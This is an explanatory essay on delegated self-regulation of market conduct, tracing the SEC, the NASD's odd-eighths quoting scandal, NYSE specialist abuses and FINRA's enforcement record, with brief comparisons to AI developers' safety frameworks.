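# Delegated self-regulation of market conduct and its limits

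## What delegated self-regulation is and why governments use it

Delegated self-regulation is an arrangement in which an industry body writes and enforces rules for the firms in its own industry, under a statute or a government agency's recognition and supervision. The best-known examples are in the securities industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees these bodies in the United States, describes the American system in its *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004). Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must by law join a body that sets standards, examines its members and punishes those that break its rules. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Colombia have comparable arrangements. Other governments never adopted the idea, or adopted it and later abandoned it. Carson (2011), in *Self-Regulation in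 Securities Markets*, a survey for the World Bank, found that self-regulation had a minor role in Europe and the Middle East, a strong role in North America and a growing role in several Latin American countries.

The rules at issue concern market conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers, their counterparties (the other parties to their deals) and each other. Conduct is separate from solvency, since a stockbroker with ample capital can still talk a pensioner into a bond that benefits only the stockbroker, and a firm can go bankrupt despite treating everyone honestly.

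The industry body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. It is private, funded by the industry, and writes and enforces rules for the industry's firms. There is no agreed international definition, but Skiles (2006), in *Self-Regulation in Financial Markets*, surveyed SROs for an international group of them and found eight shared features, including active government supervision, authority to discipline members and a real role for industry people in governance. In Carson's account, a full SRO makes rules, checks whether members follow them, and investigates and punishes those that do not. It can normally act only against its members, so if a broker, an investor and a company director rig a share price together, the SRO can pursue only the broker.

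An SRO's supervisor is the public agency that approves its rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can discipline it. In January 1938, Senator Francis Maloney introduced an early bill setting out such powers for American over-the-counter dealers, who trade directly with customers and each other rather than on an exchange. The first version, which the Investment Bankers Conference (1938), a voluntary dealers' association, sent to its members, let the SEC cancel an excessive penalty, order an association to admit a dealer it had turned away, or strike out a rule. On certain subjects, the SEC could request a new rule and add it itself if the association did nothing. It could also revoke the association's registration or remove an officer who had failed to enforce the rules.

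### From one firm's policy to rules with legal force

Self-regulation in the loosest sense begins inside a single firm. Brokerages have compliance staff who check what their salespeople sell, and Carson puts these internal controls at the base of a pyramid with the government regulator at the top. A firm that adopts a policy voluntarily can also rewrite it. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, publish policies of roughly this kind. A developer's safety framework states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

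The next form is a trade association's code, which may be only advice or may bind every member. When Carson wrote, the Brazilian association ANBIMA had binding codes for bond trading, investment funds and private banking, although it had no statutory backing and membership was voluntary. Single-firm policies and codes like these are voluntary self-regulation, meaning rules that firms adopt and police, alone or through an association, without legal compulsion. The boundary between voluntary and delegated self-regulation is not sharp. ANBIMA had written understandings with the Brazilian securities regulator about its role, and French regulations may require firms to implement standards that the dealers' association has set.

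Voluntary rules can strongly constrain members when membership is valuable. The forerunner of the London Stock Exchange issued a rulebook in 1812, fined members who broke it and barred non-members from the premises. English law at the time prohibited some of the most common trades, so the exchange's rules were the only way to settle disputes over them, as Skiles notes. A broker who lost his membership therefore lost his place of business and his means of holding others to their agreements.

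American over-the-counter dealers had no common trading floor from which anyone could be excluded. Prominent investment banks formed the Investment Bankers Conference in 1936 as a national voluntary body, but only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers joined, according to the SEC's release. The Conference's director, Wallace Fulton, conceded in his covering letter on the Maloney bill that fully effective self-regulation would be difficult, perhaps impossible, without express backing in law. Congress provided that backing later in 1938 with the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of dealers to register with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year.

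The statutory SRO, whose rules have legal force, is at the far end of the range. Its members are usually bound by a membership agreement as well as by the statute. Carson reports that in the United States this contract gives an SRO more power over its members than the government regulator would have under the law. Universal membership doesn't always require a statute. At the time of his survey, all Japanese securities firms had joined the Japan Securities Dealers Association, though no law required them to.

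### The case for delegating

The most obvious reason to delegate is the number of firms. William O. Douglas (1938), then chairman of the SEC, wrote in a memorandum to President Roosevelt supporting Maloney's bill that the dealers were "widely scattered and unorganized" and that regulating them one by one would be "a stupendous task". Nobody seems to have had a firm count, which somewhat supports his point. Time magazine put the number of active dealers that year at more than 9,000, about 50% more than the SEC's later figure. Douglas estimated that overseeing an association would cost the Commission no more than $50,000 in the first year and never more than $100,000 a year. He called this a small fraction of the cost of direct regulation, but gave no figure for that cost. He also argued that strict rules for the exchanges would achieve little while dealers could escape them by trading over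 the counter.

Officials did not expect the industry to police itself perfectly. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* opens with a remark by John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, that beyond a certain point the "sheer ineffectiveness" of direct government regulation on a wide scale offsets the risk that exchanges will be less diligent than officials would wish. His argument depends on how flawed each option is, so it is weaker when the public agency is larger or better paid, or when the industry has only a handful of firms.

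Governments also use SROs to save money, because members' fees fund them instead of taxes. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators, recommends "appropriate use" of SROs according to the size and complexity of a market. IOSCO's *Model for Effective Regulation* (2000), which its advisory committee of SROs wrote to advocate self-regulation, goes much further. It cites a government estimate that the National Futures Association, the SRO for American futures brokers, saved the federal agency $3.5 million directly over three years in the 1980s, and a further $16.2 million in costs that the agency would otherwise have taken on. The same association co-chaired the group that drafted the paper. The estimate also covers only the government's savings. Firms still pay for the SRO, and they pay twice for some of the work where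 the SRO and the supervisor cover the same ground.

Defenders of delegated self-regulation emphasize expertise most. People who trade a product every day know how someone might cheat with it. Futures and options exchanges, for example, have detailed rules against manipulation in their own contracts, and a public agency may struggle to hire anyone who could draft such rules. Skiles records a related argument that firms comply more readily with rules that reflect practical experience of the business.

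An SRO may also act faster than a government. When traders invent a new product, the SRO can amend its rulebook, which members have already agreed by contract to obey, while a government may need new legislation. The time saved depends on the supervisor, because in most countries an SRO must submit each rule change for approval, usually after public comment. The IOSCO committee itself warned that rigid review could cancel the benefit.

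The last main reason is that self-regulation can reach unethical conduct that is not fraud. To win a fraud case, a prosecutor generally has to prove deception. Maloney's bill required an association's rules to promote "just and equitable principles of trade", a phrase broad enough to cover a dealer who tells no lies but charges a naive customer far above the market price. Congress could have tried to list every such practice in a statute, but the committee reports of 1938, quoted in the SEC's release, rejected "a minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law". A loose standard is risky for the accused, because competitors may judge them by a rule whose content they could not look up beforehand. The bill therefore required specific charges, a chance to answer them, a written record and a right of appeal to the SEC.

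### The case against

An SRO's members gain if its rules are weak. For example, if dealers sit on the committee that decides whether dealers must tell customers how much they add to the price of a bond, each of them stands to lose income by requiring it. The SEC describes this conflict of interest as inherent in self-regulation. Its Special Study of 1961 to 1963, which followed a series of scandals at the American Stock Exchange, concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect member firms and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant SEC oversight.

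Funding can make the conflict worse. According to *Self-Regulation Revisited*, the law firm WilmerHale's commentary on the 2004 release, the SEC feared that mergers among broker-dealers were leaving SROs dependent on fewer members for most of their income, and so reluctant to discipline those members. This danger is called capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Public agencies suffer from it too, and the IOSCO committee argued that a government regulator is not necessarily more immune to industry pressure than an SRO. That is a fair point, but an SRO is much closer to the industry because its members sit on its board and fund it through their fees.

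Firms that write their own rules may be tempted to make them lax, but established firms can also use strict rules to keep out newcomers or hold up prices. The 1792 agreement from which the New York Stock Exchange descends required its signatories to give each other preference in buying and selling, which protected the brokers more obviously than it protected their customers. The Maloney Act's drafters knew about this problem, and their bill opened membership to any dealer without a disqualifying record, subject to limits that the SEC accepted. It also barred rules that discriminated unfairly or fixed minimum commissions.

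Yet the same bill let an association forbid its members from giving outsiders better terms than the public got. A dealer who stayed out would lose the trade discounts that dealers depend on. The clause was a clever way to address the poor turnout of 1936. It also meant that being refused membership could ruin a firm, so the right to appeal a refusal mattered a great deal.

A third danger is that an SRO may conceal its failures. The supervisor delegates so that it does not have to examine every firm itself, so it relies on the SRO for much of its information. An SRO that has missed a fraud has strong reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would hurt its members' business and invite government intervention. According to the SEC's summary, Congress recognised that an industry might use self-regulation to avoid regulation altogether.

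Even a well-informed supervisor may be unable to use its heaviest penalty, withdrawing an SRO's licence. Carson points out that most SROs are monopolies in practice, and a regulator can hardly do this to a country's only stock exchange. He also warns governments against using delegation to make up for a weak or underfunded regulator, because in his view an SRO can add to a strong public agency but cannot replace one.

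Most remedies for these dangers reduce the benefits of delegating. By 2011 good practice in developed markets was for independent directors to hold at least half the seats on an SRO's board. When the SEC proposed independent majorities in 2004, the brokers' trade association objected that SROs would lose the industry knowledge on which their legitimacy rested. The objection was self-serving, but it had some merit. Close supervision has a similar drawback, because the more carefully an agency vets each rule and re-examines each firm, the less time and money delegation saves.

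### Six questions

Whether a scheme can avoid these dangers depends on its design and its industry. Six conditions matter most, and each can be asked as a question about any scheme, voluntary or delegated.

- Coverage: does the scheme take in every firm able to do the harm, so that none can stay outside it or leave it?
- Independence: are the body's board, staff and money outside the control of the firms it regulates?
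- Access: can the body inspect a firm's records and systems without the firm's consent?
- Sanctions: do the penalties cost a firm more than the breach earns it, once weighted by the chance of detection? A fine of $1 million with a one-in-ten chance of detection amounts to an expected cost of $100,000, and a firm that makes $500,000 from the breach still comes out ahead.
- Public backstop: is there a government authority that is able to act if the industry body does not, and willing to?
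- Shared stake: does one firm's failure cost the other firms enough that they want it policed?

Securities dealing alone is not enough to test all six properly. It has the longest record, but its SROs have much in common. A public agency backs nearly all of them, and money can usually repair the loss when a broker cheats a customer. Money cannot undo a serious accident at a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant, and the public may hold it against companies that had nothing to do with it, so careful operators have a strong reason to worry about careless ones. The chemical industry's programme also began as voluntary, with no statute requiring companies to join. As in securities, AI products change quickly, and the developers' own staff often understand them better than officials do. The worst harm from AI could also fall on people who never dealt with the company, as in nuclear power and chemicals.

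## American securities dealers and exchanges, 1934 to 2007

### The bargain of 1934 and 1938

By 1934 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a rulebook, committees to enforce it and the power to expel members. The Securities Exchange Act of that year kept this system and gave the newly created SEC authority over it. Each national exchange had to register with the SEC and have rules for disciplining its members, and it policed its own floor day to day. The SEC could suspend or withdraw an exchange's registration and, on certain subjects, change its rules. Douglas later compared the government's role to keeping a loaded, well-oiled shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it.

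Over-the-counter dealers took longer to reach the same arrangement. Investment houses had founded a trade association in 1912, but it could not enforce its standards, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Self Help and the New Deal*. The National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal statute, let industries write codes of competition with legal force, and the investment bankers drafted theirs in late 1933. The Supreme Court struck down the statute in 1935. Administration officials asked the SEC to enforce the bankers' code, but the SEC favoured an independent self-regulatory body. The Maloney Act gave such a body legal force, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under it in August 1939.

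The law did not require dealers to join, but the trade discounts reserved for members were the main reason to do so. Suppose a member sells a bond to the public for $1,000 and to fellow members for $980. A member who resells it at the public price earns $20, while an outsider, who pays $1,000, earns nothing. The SEC Historical Society's *Elaborating an Institution* calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization" and counts it among the chief benefits to the industry from the arrangement.

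Even so, only 2,616 firms had joined by the end of 1939, fewer than half of the dealers then in business by the SEC's later estimate. Coverage, the first of the six conditions, took decades to complete. Congress brought the remaining dealers under direct SEC regulation in 1964, and in 1983 it required them to join a registered association, which in practice meant the NASD. The drafters of the Maloney Act had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but a second did not register for 36 years, and it dealt only with municipal bonds. The SEC therefore had no other association to turn to if the NASD did its job badly.

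The NASD could censure, fine, suspend or expel its members and inspect their books and records, but for years it had hardly anyone to do this work. Unpaid officers and committee members ran its fourteen districts. By 1947 it had enough staff to examine a third of its members' main offices each year, but it did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962.

The SEC used its reserve powers in these early years, mostly to stop the NASD from shutting out competitors. In 1942 it disallowed a minimum capital rule that would have forced out weaker dealers, reasoning that Congress had wanted the association to be open. In 1945 it ruled that the NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices.

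### The Special Study and the 1975 amendments

The SEC's Special Study of 1963 criticised the NASD for relying too heavily on committees and for lacking professional managers. The NASD raised its fees, hired more staff and in 1964 appointed its first paid president, a broker named Robert Haack. By 1973 it had about 100 people in Washington and 300 in the field.

The Special Study's staff had also looked at whether over-the-counter dealers competed with one another. They described dealers who refused to trade at their quoted prices, traded ahead of their own customers, shared information about customers' orders with rivals, or let committees set wide spreads between buying and selling prices. Traders called the friendlier of these practices "holding hands". The staff warned that rules suited to a competitive market might be inadequate where dealers only appeared to compete. Three decades later,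 the SEC (1996) found several of the same practices and quoted the warning at length in its report on the NASD and the Nasdaq market.

Until 1975, the SEC had few usable penalties against self-regulatory organizations. It could generally only terminate an organization's registration or write a rule of its own. In 1966 it began proceedings to withdraw the registration of the San Francisco Mining Exchange, but it could hardly have closed the NYSE that way.

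The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 gave the SEC intermediate powers over SROs. SROs now had to get SEC approval for rule changes, and the SEC could add, delete or amend their rules and censure or restrict an SRO that failed to enforce them. That spring the SEC also ended the fixed minimum commissions that NYSE brokers had charged since 1792, the exchange rule that cost customers the most. Between 1980 and 1992 the SEC used its new disciplinary powers in four cases, all much smaller than a later one, against exchanges in Philadelphia, Boston and Chicago and a clearing company in the Midwest.

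### How dealers quoted prices in eighths

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, a computerised system for displaying dealers' prices, which it both owned and regulated. By the mid-1990s nearly 6,000 securities traded there, and only the NYSE was larger.

Nasdaq dealers known as market makers post a bid, at which they will buy a stock, and a higher ask, at which they will sell it. The gap between one firm's bid and its ask is its dealer spread. A customer's cost depends on the inside spread, which is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask from any firm. In an example from the SEC, three firms quote $20 to $20¾, $20¼ to $21 and $20½ to $21¼. Each has a dealer spread of 75 cents, but the highest bid is $20½ and the lowest ask is $20¾, so the inside spread is 25 cents.

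At the time, prices for most stocks above $10 moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Every price in the example is an even eighth (2/8, 4/8, 6/8 or a whole dollar), and if all the firms keep to even eighths, the inside spread can never be less than 25 cents. If a fourth firm bids $20⅝, the inside spread falls to 12.5 cents. A customer selling 1,000 shares then receives $20,625 instead of $20,500, and one who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $125 instead of $250.

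The fourth firm's rivals would not have welcomed that bid. Market makers usually filled their own customers' orders in-house at the best price on the screen, even when another firm was quoting it. A higher bid therefore raised the price that every other firm had to pay its customers, and it brought the bidder little extra business.

Traders testified that, by convention, they quoted a stock only in even eighths if its dealer spread was 75 cents or more, and could use every eighth if the dealer spread was narrower. The SEC calculated that before May 1994, market makers followed this convention in more than 90% of the roughly 1,900 American stocks priced above $10 in Nasdaq's top tier. They quoted about 78% of those stocks in even eighths.

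### Christie and Schultz, and their critics

Without subpoenas or inside information, the finance professors Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* They found that odd-eighth quotes were almost absent in 70 of the stocks, including Apple Computer, but more common in comparable NYSE stocks. Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the pattern, nor did an earlier theory that traders settle on coarse prices to save haggling. The study left open whether the dealers were colluding tacitly, keeping prices up through mutual understanding without an explicit agreement.

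Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco Systems and Microsoft began quoting in odd eighths. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50%. Dealers in Apple began quoting in odd eighths on the next trading day.

The newspaper coverage may not explain all of the drop in spreads. On 24 May, that same week, about a hundred traders had met at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns, according to the SEC's *Appendix* (1996) to its report. The president of their trade association told them to narrow spreads voluntarily or have regulators do it for them. NASD officers then showed slides of large stocks with wide spreads, including Amgen, Apple and Microsoft. The drop shows that dealers could halve the spread overnight when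 they wanted to, but not how much of it was due to the study and how much to the meeting.

Other economists doubted that the dealers had colluded. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on the screen. A dealer gains little by improving a quote under that system, so spreads in some stocks stay wide for ordinary economic reasons, and Godek argued that the same reasons explained which stocks lacked odd eighths. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, built a model in which competition does not necessarily push spreads down to cost when prices can move only in fixed steps. In their model, dealers could also keep spreads up by avoiding odd eighths, so it does not rule out collusion.

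Some of the research came from people working for one side of the litigation. According to Cornerstone Research's *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation* page, economists retained by the defendants found collusion "extraordinarily unlikely" as an explanation. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, disclosed that he was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers. His test was still a good one. If wide spreads reflected the cost of trading a stock, they should have stayed relatively wide when the company moved to another exchange. Barclay found that spreads fell at once for the stocks that had lacked odd-eighth quotes, but not for the others.

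Godek's explanation also does not easily account for the speed of the changes. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, followed 67 stocks in which dealers began using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. The switch often took no more than a day and spreads changed sharply with it, but a company's economic characteristics seldom change that fast.

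The evidence that was hardest for the dealers to explain came from Instinet, a private trading system open to brokers and large investors but not to the public. The same firms quoted the same stocks there anonymously, and the SEC found that they used odd and even eighths about equally. About 85% of their Instinet quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Preference trading can explain part of this, since dealers did not have to give their own customers the better prices they quoted on Instinet, but not why dealers telephoned colleagues who had narrowed a spread on Nasdaq and told them to widen it again.

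### The Justice Department's case

Those telephone calls were central to the government's cases. The Justice Department opened its investigation in the summer of 1994, issued more than 350 civil demands for evidence and took more than 225 depositions, according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (1996). On 17 July 1996 the department sued 24 firms, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, for price fixing and settled with them the same day.

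The Justice Department (1996) alleged that senior traders taught newcomers that quoting these stocks in eighths was unprofessional. A trader who did so by mistake soon got a call asking for a correction. One who persisted might be told "You're spoiling it for everybody", or find that other firms refused to trade with him. The Department found no express agreement among all the market makers, but it treated the convention and the pressure behind it as an agreement.

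The Justice Department had no legal power to collect damages or fines in a case of this kind, so it concentrated on detection. Under the terms in its *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), each firm had to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its traders' telephone hours, up to 70 hours a week, and hand over any suspicious conversation within ten business days. Government lawyers could arrive unannounced and listen in. Private investors could not use the tapes as evidence, and their lawyers objected, but a judge approved the settlement in April 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement OKd in Case Against Brokers*.

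The investors did better in their own lawsuit. CBS News reported that 37 brokerages, which denied any wrongdoing, settled for $1.027 billion, then the largest civil antitrust settlement in history. The settlement covered trades in 1,659 securities between May 1989 and July 1996. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000) put the number of claimants at about 1.25 million, which averages roughly $820 each before legal fees.

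Even a billion dollars may have been less than the dealers gained. If the convention added an eighth to the inside spread, a customer lost half of that, 6.25 cents a share, on each purchase or sale. Nasdaq's volume in 1994 was about 74 billion shares. If customers were overcharged on only a tenth of those shares, they would have lost about $460 million in that year alone. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the true loss, but it suggests how large a penalty must be to match the gains from a practice that goes unchallenged for years.

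### What the NASD knew

The NASD's own committees had discussed the convention four years before the professors published. In August 1989 the NYSE wrote to a Nasdaq company, pointing out that spreads were wider on Nasdaq and inviting it to move. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter in June 1990. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread would get telephone calls about it. Seven of the nine members present worked for market makers. The committee decided that the ethic was an "internal" matter for a traders' association to handle. NASD lawyers and surveillance staff attended the meeting, but the NASD did not investigate.

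Two years later a senior executive reported in a memo that the average inside spread had grown 63%, from $0.226 at the start of 1989 to $0.369 in May 1992. He listed several possible causes, including dealers' growing use of private trading systems. He also wrote that firms that narrowed spreads came under peer pressure. He said his evidence for this was anecdotal, but he had heard it from enough people to believe it. His colleagues asked for specific examples and dropped the matter when he had none. But finding examples was the NASD's job. It had the right to inspect members' records, and Nasdaq's computers stored every quote. The SEC later confirmed the convention from more than 18 million quote changes in that data. The access condition was therefore met, but it made no difference because nobody at the NASD used the data to look for the convention.

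When the Christie and Schultz study became public, the NASD started a publicity campaign against it and commissioned economists to rebut it. Under an earlier research contract, the NASD could block publication of a consultant's results for $1,000. From 1992 to 1994 the NASD and Nasdaq raised their combined marketing budget from $24 million to $43 million, while the share of their staff who worked on regulation fell from 37.7% to 35.7%.

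At nearly every level, the NASD had failed to stay independent of the firms it regulated. The by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board, and market makers dominated the committees that mattered most to trading. Committees of local members decided which disciplinary cases the staff could bring, judged those cases and chose which firms could join. Under a "customer service" policy, NASD managers even asked firms to rate the examiners who had inspected them.

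The NASD's enforcement closely followed the interests of market makers. They disliked a small group of firms that traded quickly against them through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders. The NASD set up a telephone line for complaints about the system, ran special sweeps of these firms and delayed membership applications from others likely to trade in the same way. The SEC did not clear the firms of wrongdoing, but it compared their treatment with that of market makers who refused to trade at their own quoted prices. In 1994 the NASD received several thousand complaints about such refusals. That year it brought two formal cases over refusals against firms that were also NYSE members, a group that included the largest firms in the business. When the NASD found a violation, it usually sent a warning letter or imposed a small fine, so the sanctions condition failed as well.

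In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The settlement and the NASD's own reforms, which drew on a review led by the former senator Warren Rudman, made these changes:

- People from outside the industry took a majority of seats on the main board and half the seats on the boards of two new subsidiaries, one for regulation and one for running Nasdaq.
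- Local committees lost their veto over disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers took over the running of hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel.
- The NASD agreed to propose an explicit ban on coordinating quotes and on punishing firms that offered better prices.
- It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, including a record that would follow each order from receipt to execution.

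Soon after the report, the SEC also adopted rules, first proposed in 1995, that required dealers to show the public the better prices they had been offering on private systems and to display customers' orders that improved on the dealer's quote. This was probably more important than the ban, since a customer's order could now narrow the spread without a dealer having to undercut the others. Old habits did not disappear entirely, however, and Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers still used odd price steps more readily when they could quote anonymously and so avoid retaliation from other dealers.

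Government oversight worked in the end, but only after two academics and several journalists had found the problem. The SEC conceded that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Its workload is a reasonable excuse. According to its annual report (SEC 1996), it supervised about 8,500 broker-dealers with more than 530,000 registered representatives in 1996, and it depended on the NASD to watch them. It helped that the Justice Department had its own statute to enforce and no relationship with the NASD to protect.

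A shared stake did not by itself make self-regulation protect customers. Market makers had a strong common interest and policed each other keenly, within minutes and without a rulebook, but they were enforcing their own pricing convention. They did so because a rival's better price cost them money the same day, whereas overcharging a customer cost them nothing until the lawsuits arrived.

### The New York Stock Exchange

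The NYSE matched orders on a trading floor, where a firm called a specialist handled each stock. When one customer wanted to buy and another wanted to sell, the specialist had to let them trade with each other, and could trade for its own account only to fill gaps in supply or demand. A specialist could profit by breaking this rule. If one customer would sell at $20.00 and another would pay $20.05, it could buy from the first, sell to the second and keep five cents a share, even though the customers could have traded without it. It could also trade ahead, for example by selling its own shares at a good price while a customer's order to sell was waiting.

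In 2004 five specialist firms paid about $242 million to settle charges of improper trading. In 2005 the SEC found that specialists' improper trading had cost customers more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003, and that the NYSE had failed to police it. The exchange accepted a censure and set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulatory work. Again, the exchange had access to the evidence, since the misconduct took place on its own floor and in its own trading records.

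By then the exchange was also in trouble over its chairman's pay. In August 2003 it disclosed that Richard Grasso would receive $139.5 million in accumulated savings and retirement benefits, and he resigned the next month. New York's attorney general sued to recover much of the money, but state courts dismissed the last of the claims in 2008 and Grasso kept it. For self-regulation, the conflict of interest was a bigger problem than the amount, which drew most of the attention. Grasso ran the body that disciplined Wall Street firms, and the heads of some of those firms sat on the board that approved his pay. This does not prove that he went easy on them, though his pay and the specialists' misconduct both grew under the same board. Late in 2003 the exchange replaced the board with directors independent of the securities firms, and had its chief regulator report to a committee of those directors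 instead of to the chief executive.

A different conflict of interest arose as exchanges became for-profit companies. The NYSE had belonged to its members for two centuries. In March 2006 it merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and became part of a for-profit, publicly traded company. Its revenue came from trading and listings, and traders and listed companies could go elsewhere if they found its regulation too strict. Spending on surveillance reduced profits. The exchange also listed its parent company's shares, so it had to judge whether its parent met its listing standards. In its 2004 release on self-regulation, the SEC had added shareholders to the groups whose interests could conflict with an SRO's regulatory duties, alongside members, listed companies and the market business itself.

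The change in ownership probably intensified this conflict more than it created it. The NASD was a non-profit throughout the odd-eighths affair, yet it treated wide spreads mainly as a reason companies might leave for the NYSE.

### Separating the regulator from the market

The Rudman committee concluded in 1995 that the NASD had failed to clearly separate regulating dealers from running a stock market. Putting these functions in separate subsidiaries solved only part of the problem, because their shared parent still had an interest in Nasdaq's success. In 2000 the NASD's members voted to sell Nasdaq to outside investors. Nasdaq began operating as an exchange in its own right in 2006, and the SEC (2006) approved changes to the NASD's rules to reflect the separation. The NYSE was more cautious. It moved its regulatory staff into a non-profit subsidiary, NYSE Regulation, which still belonged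 to the exchange's parent company.

Until 2007, nearly 200 brokerages, including the biggest, belonged to both the NYSE and the NASD, and had to follow two rulebooks and undergo two sets of examinations. In July 2007 the NASD took over the NYSE's work of examining and disciplining brokerages and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Many small firms had opposed the plan because it ended their equal vote in elections for most of the board. Each NASD member received $35,000 in connection with the deal. The NYSE kept the surveillance of trading on its own market. FINRA owned no stock exchange, so it had no listings to lose by being strict with dealers, but its income still came largely from the firms it regulated.

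## FINRA since 2007 and the legal limits on private enforcement

### Members, board and money

Almost every firm that trades securities with the American public must belong to FINRA. It had 3,184 member firms in 2025, down from 3,249 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The number of registered representatives, the licensed staff who sell securities, is growing, and FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 of them. More than half of the people on its register were also registered as investment advisers, who charge for advice. The SEC and the states, not FINRA, regulate their advisory work. FINRA's coverage is therefore nearly complete for brokerage but not for retail finance as a whole. A firm that finds FINRA too strict or too expensive can give up brokerage and continue as an adviser.

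FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten, and public governors hold the remaining 11 to 14. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms elect three, mid-sized firms one and large firms three, each from candidates in their own size class. The board, rather than an elected official or government agency, appoints the public governors from a list its nominating committee draws up.

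FINRA keeps fines separate from the fees that fund its ordinary work and restricts how it can spend them, which reduces any incentive to punish firms to cover salaries. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it spent $27.7 million that year on better tools for examinations, investigations and discipline. FINRA still depends on the firms' fees, although compulsory membership makes it harder for a firm to threaten to leave.

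FINRA's rule changes still need the SEC's approval, after public comment. WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule* (2026) describes one such change, a rule on which side jobs and private investments brokers must report to their employers. FINRA proposed it in January 2026 and the SEC approved it on 15 September. Those eight months are shorter than most legislation takes, but longer than the rapid response that defenders of self-regulation sometimes describe.

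### How a disciplinary case proceeds

If a customer complains that her broker traded her account constantly to earn commissions, FINRA's staff can use Rule 8210 to demand documents, information and testimony from the broker and his firm. A broker who refuses risks a permanent bar from the industry, so FINRA meets the access condition for its own members.

At the end of the investigation, the enforcement staff assess whether they have enough evidence. If they favour formal charges, they hold a "Wells call", in which they describe the proposed charges and the main evidence to the broker. He can then reply in writing. National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms* reports that FINRA extended the time to reply to 30 days in 2026. Many cases settle at about this point. If this one does not, the staff file a complaint and the case goes to a hearing.

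A panel of three normally hears the case. One is a professional hearing officer employed by FINRA, and the other two work in the industry or used to. They listen to witnesses, decide whether the broker broke a rule and set the penalty. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee of industry and outside members, which can raise or lower the penalty. The broker can then take the case to the SEC, which reviews the record afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it. The last ordinary appeal is to a federal court of appeals.

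A fine or suspension generally does not take effect while the SEC is reviewing it, but a bar or expulsion takes effect at once unless the SEC agrees to postpone it. FINRA can therefore end a career or close a firm before any public official has ruled on the case, which later caused it serious trouble in court.

### The record

FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, the source of these figures, also counted $154 million in fines, restitution and surrendered profits, up from $87 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fines alone rose from $59 million to $75 million, but Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* attributes the increase to one case, a $26 million fine on two companies of the share-trading app Robinhood. Without it, fines would have fallen by 15%.

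The decline since 2015 is steeper. FINRA pursued more than 1,300 actions that year, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number of member firms has also fallen since then, but by far less than the drop of about two-thirds in actions. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be punishing less of their misconduct. FINRA's *Key Statistics* offers another explanation, which is that formal actions exclude the many investigations that end informally or with no action. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

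FINRA rarely expels firms. Its *News Releases & Statements* includes one recent example, Reid & Rudiger, whose co-founders FINRA also barred. FINRA more often acts against individuals, and the best evidence on how well this works is what happens to brokers after they are caught.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public register, to follow about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. It called all of them financial advisers, although many were ordinary brokers. It counted six kinds of entry as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, regulators' penalties, and dismissals after an allegation. About 7% had at least one such entry, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. People with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to commit new misconduct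 as the average adviser.

Employers did punish misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers lost their jobs afterwards, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Those who were rehired typically earned about 10% less and tended to join firms where more of their new colleagues had records of misconduct. Some firms in effect specialised in hiring advisers whom other firms had dismissed.

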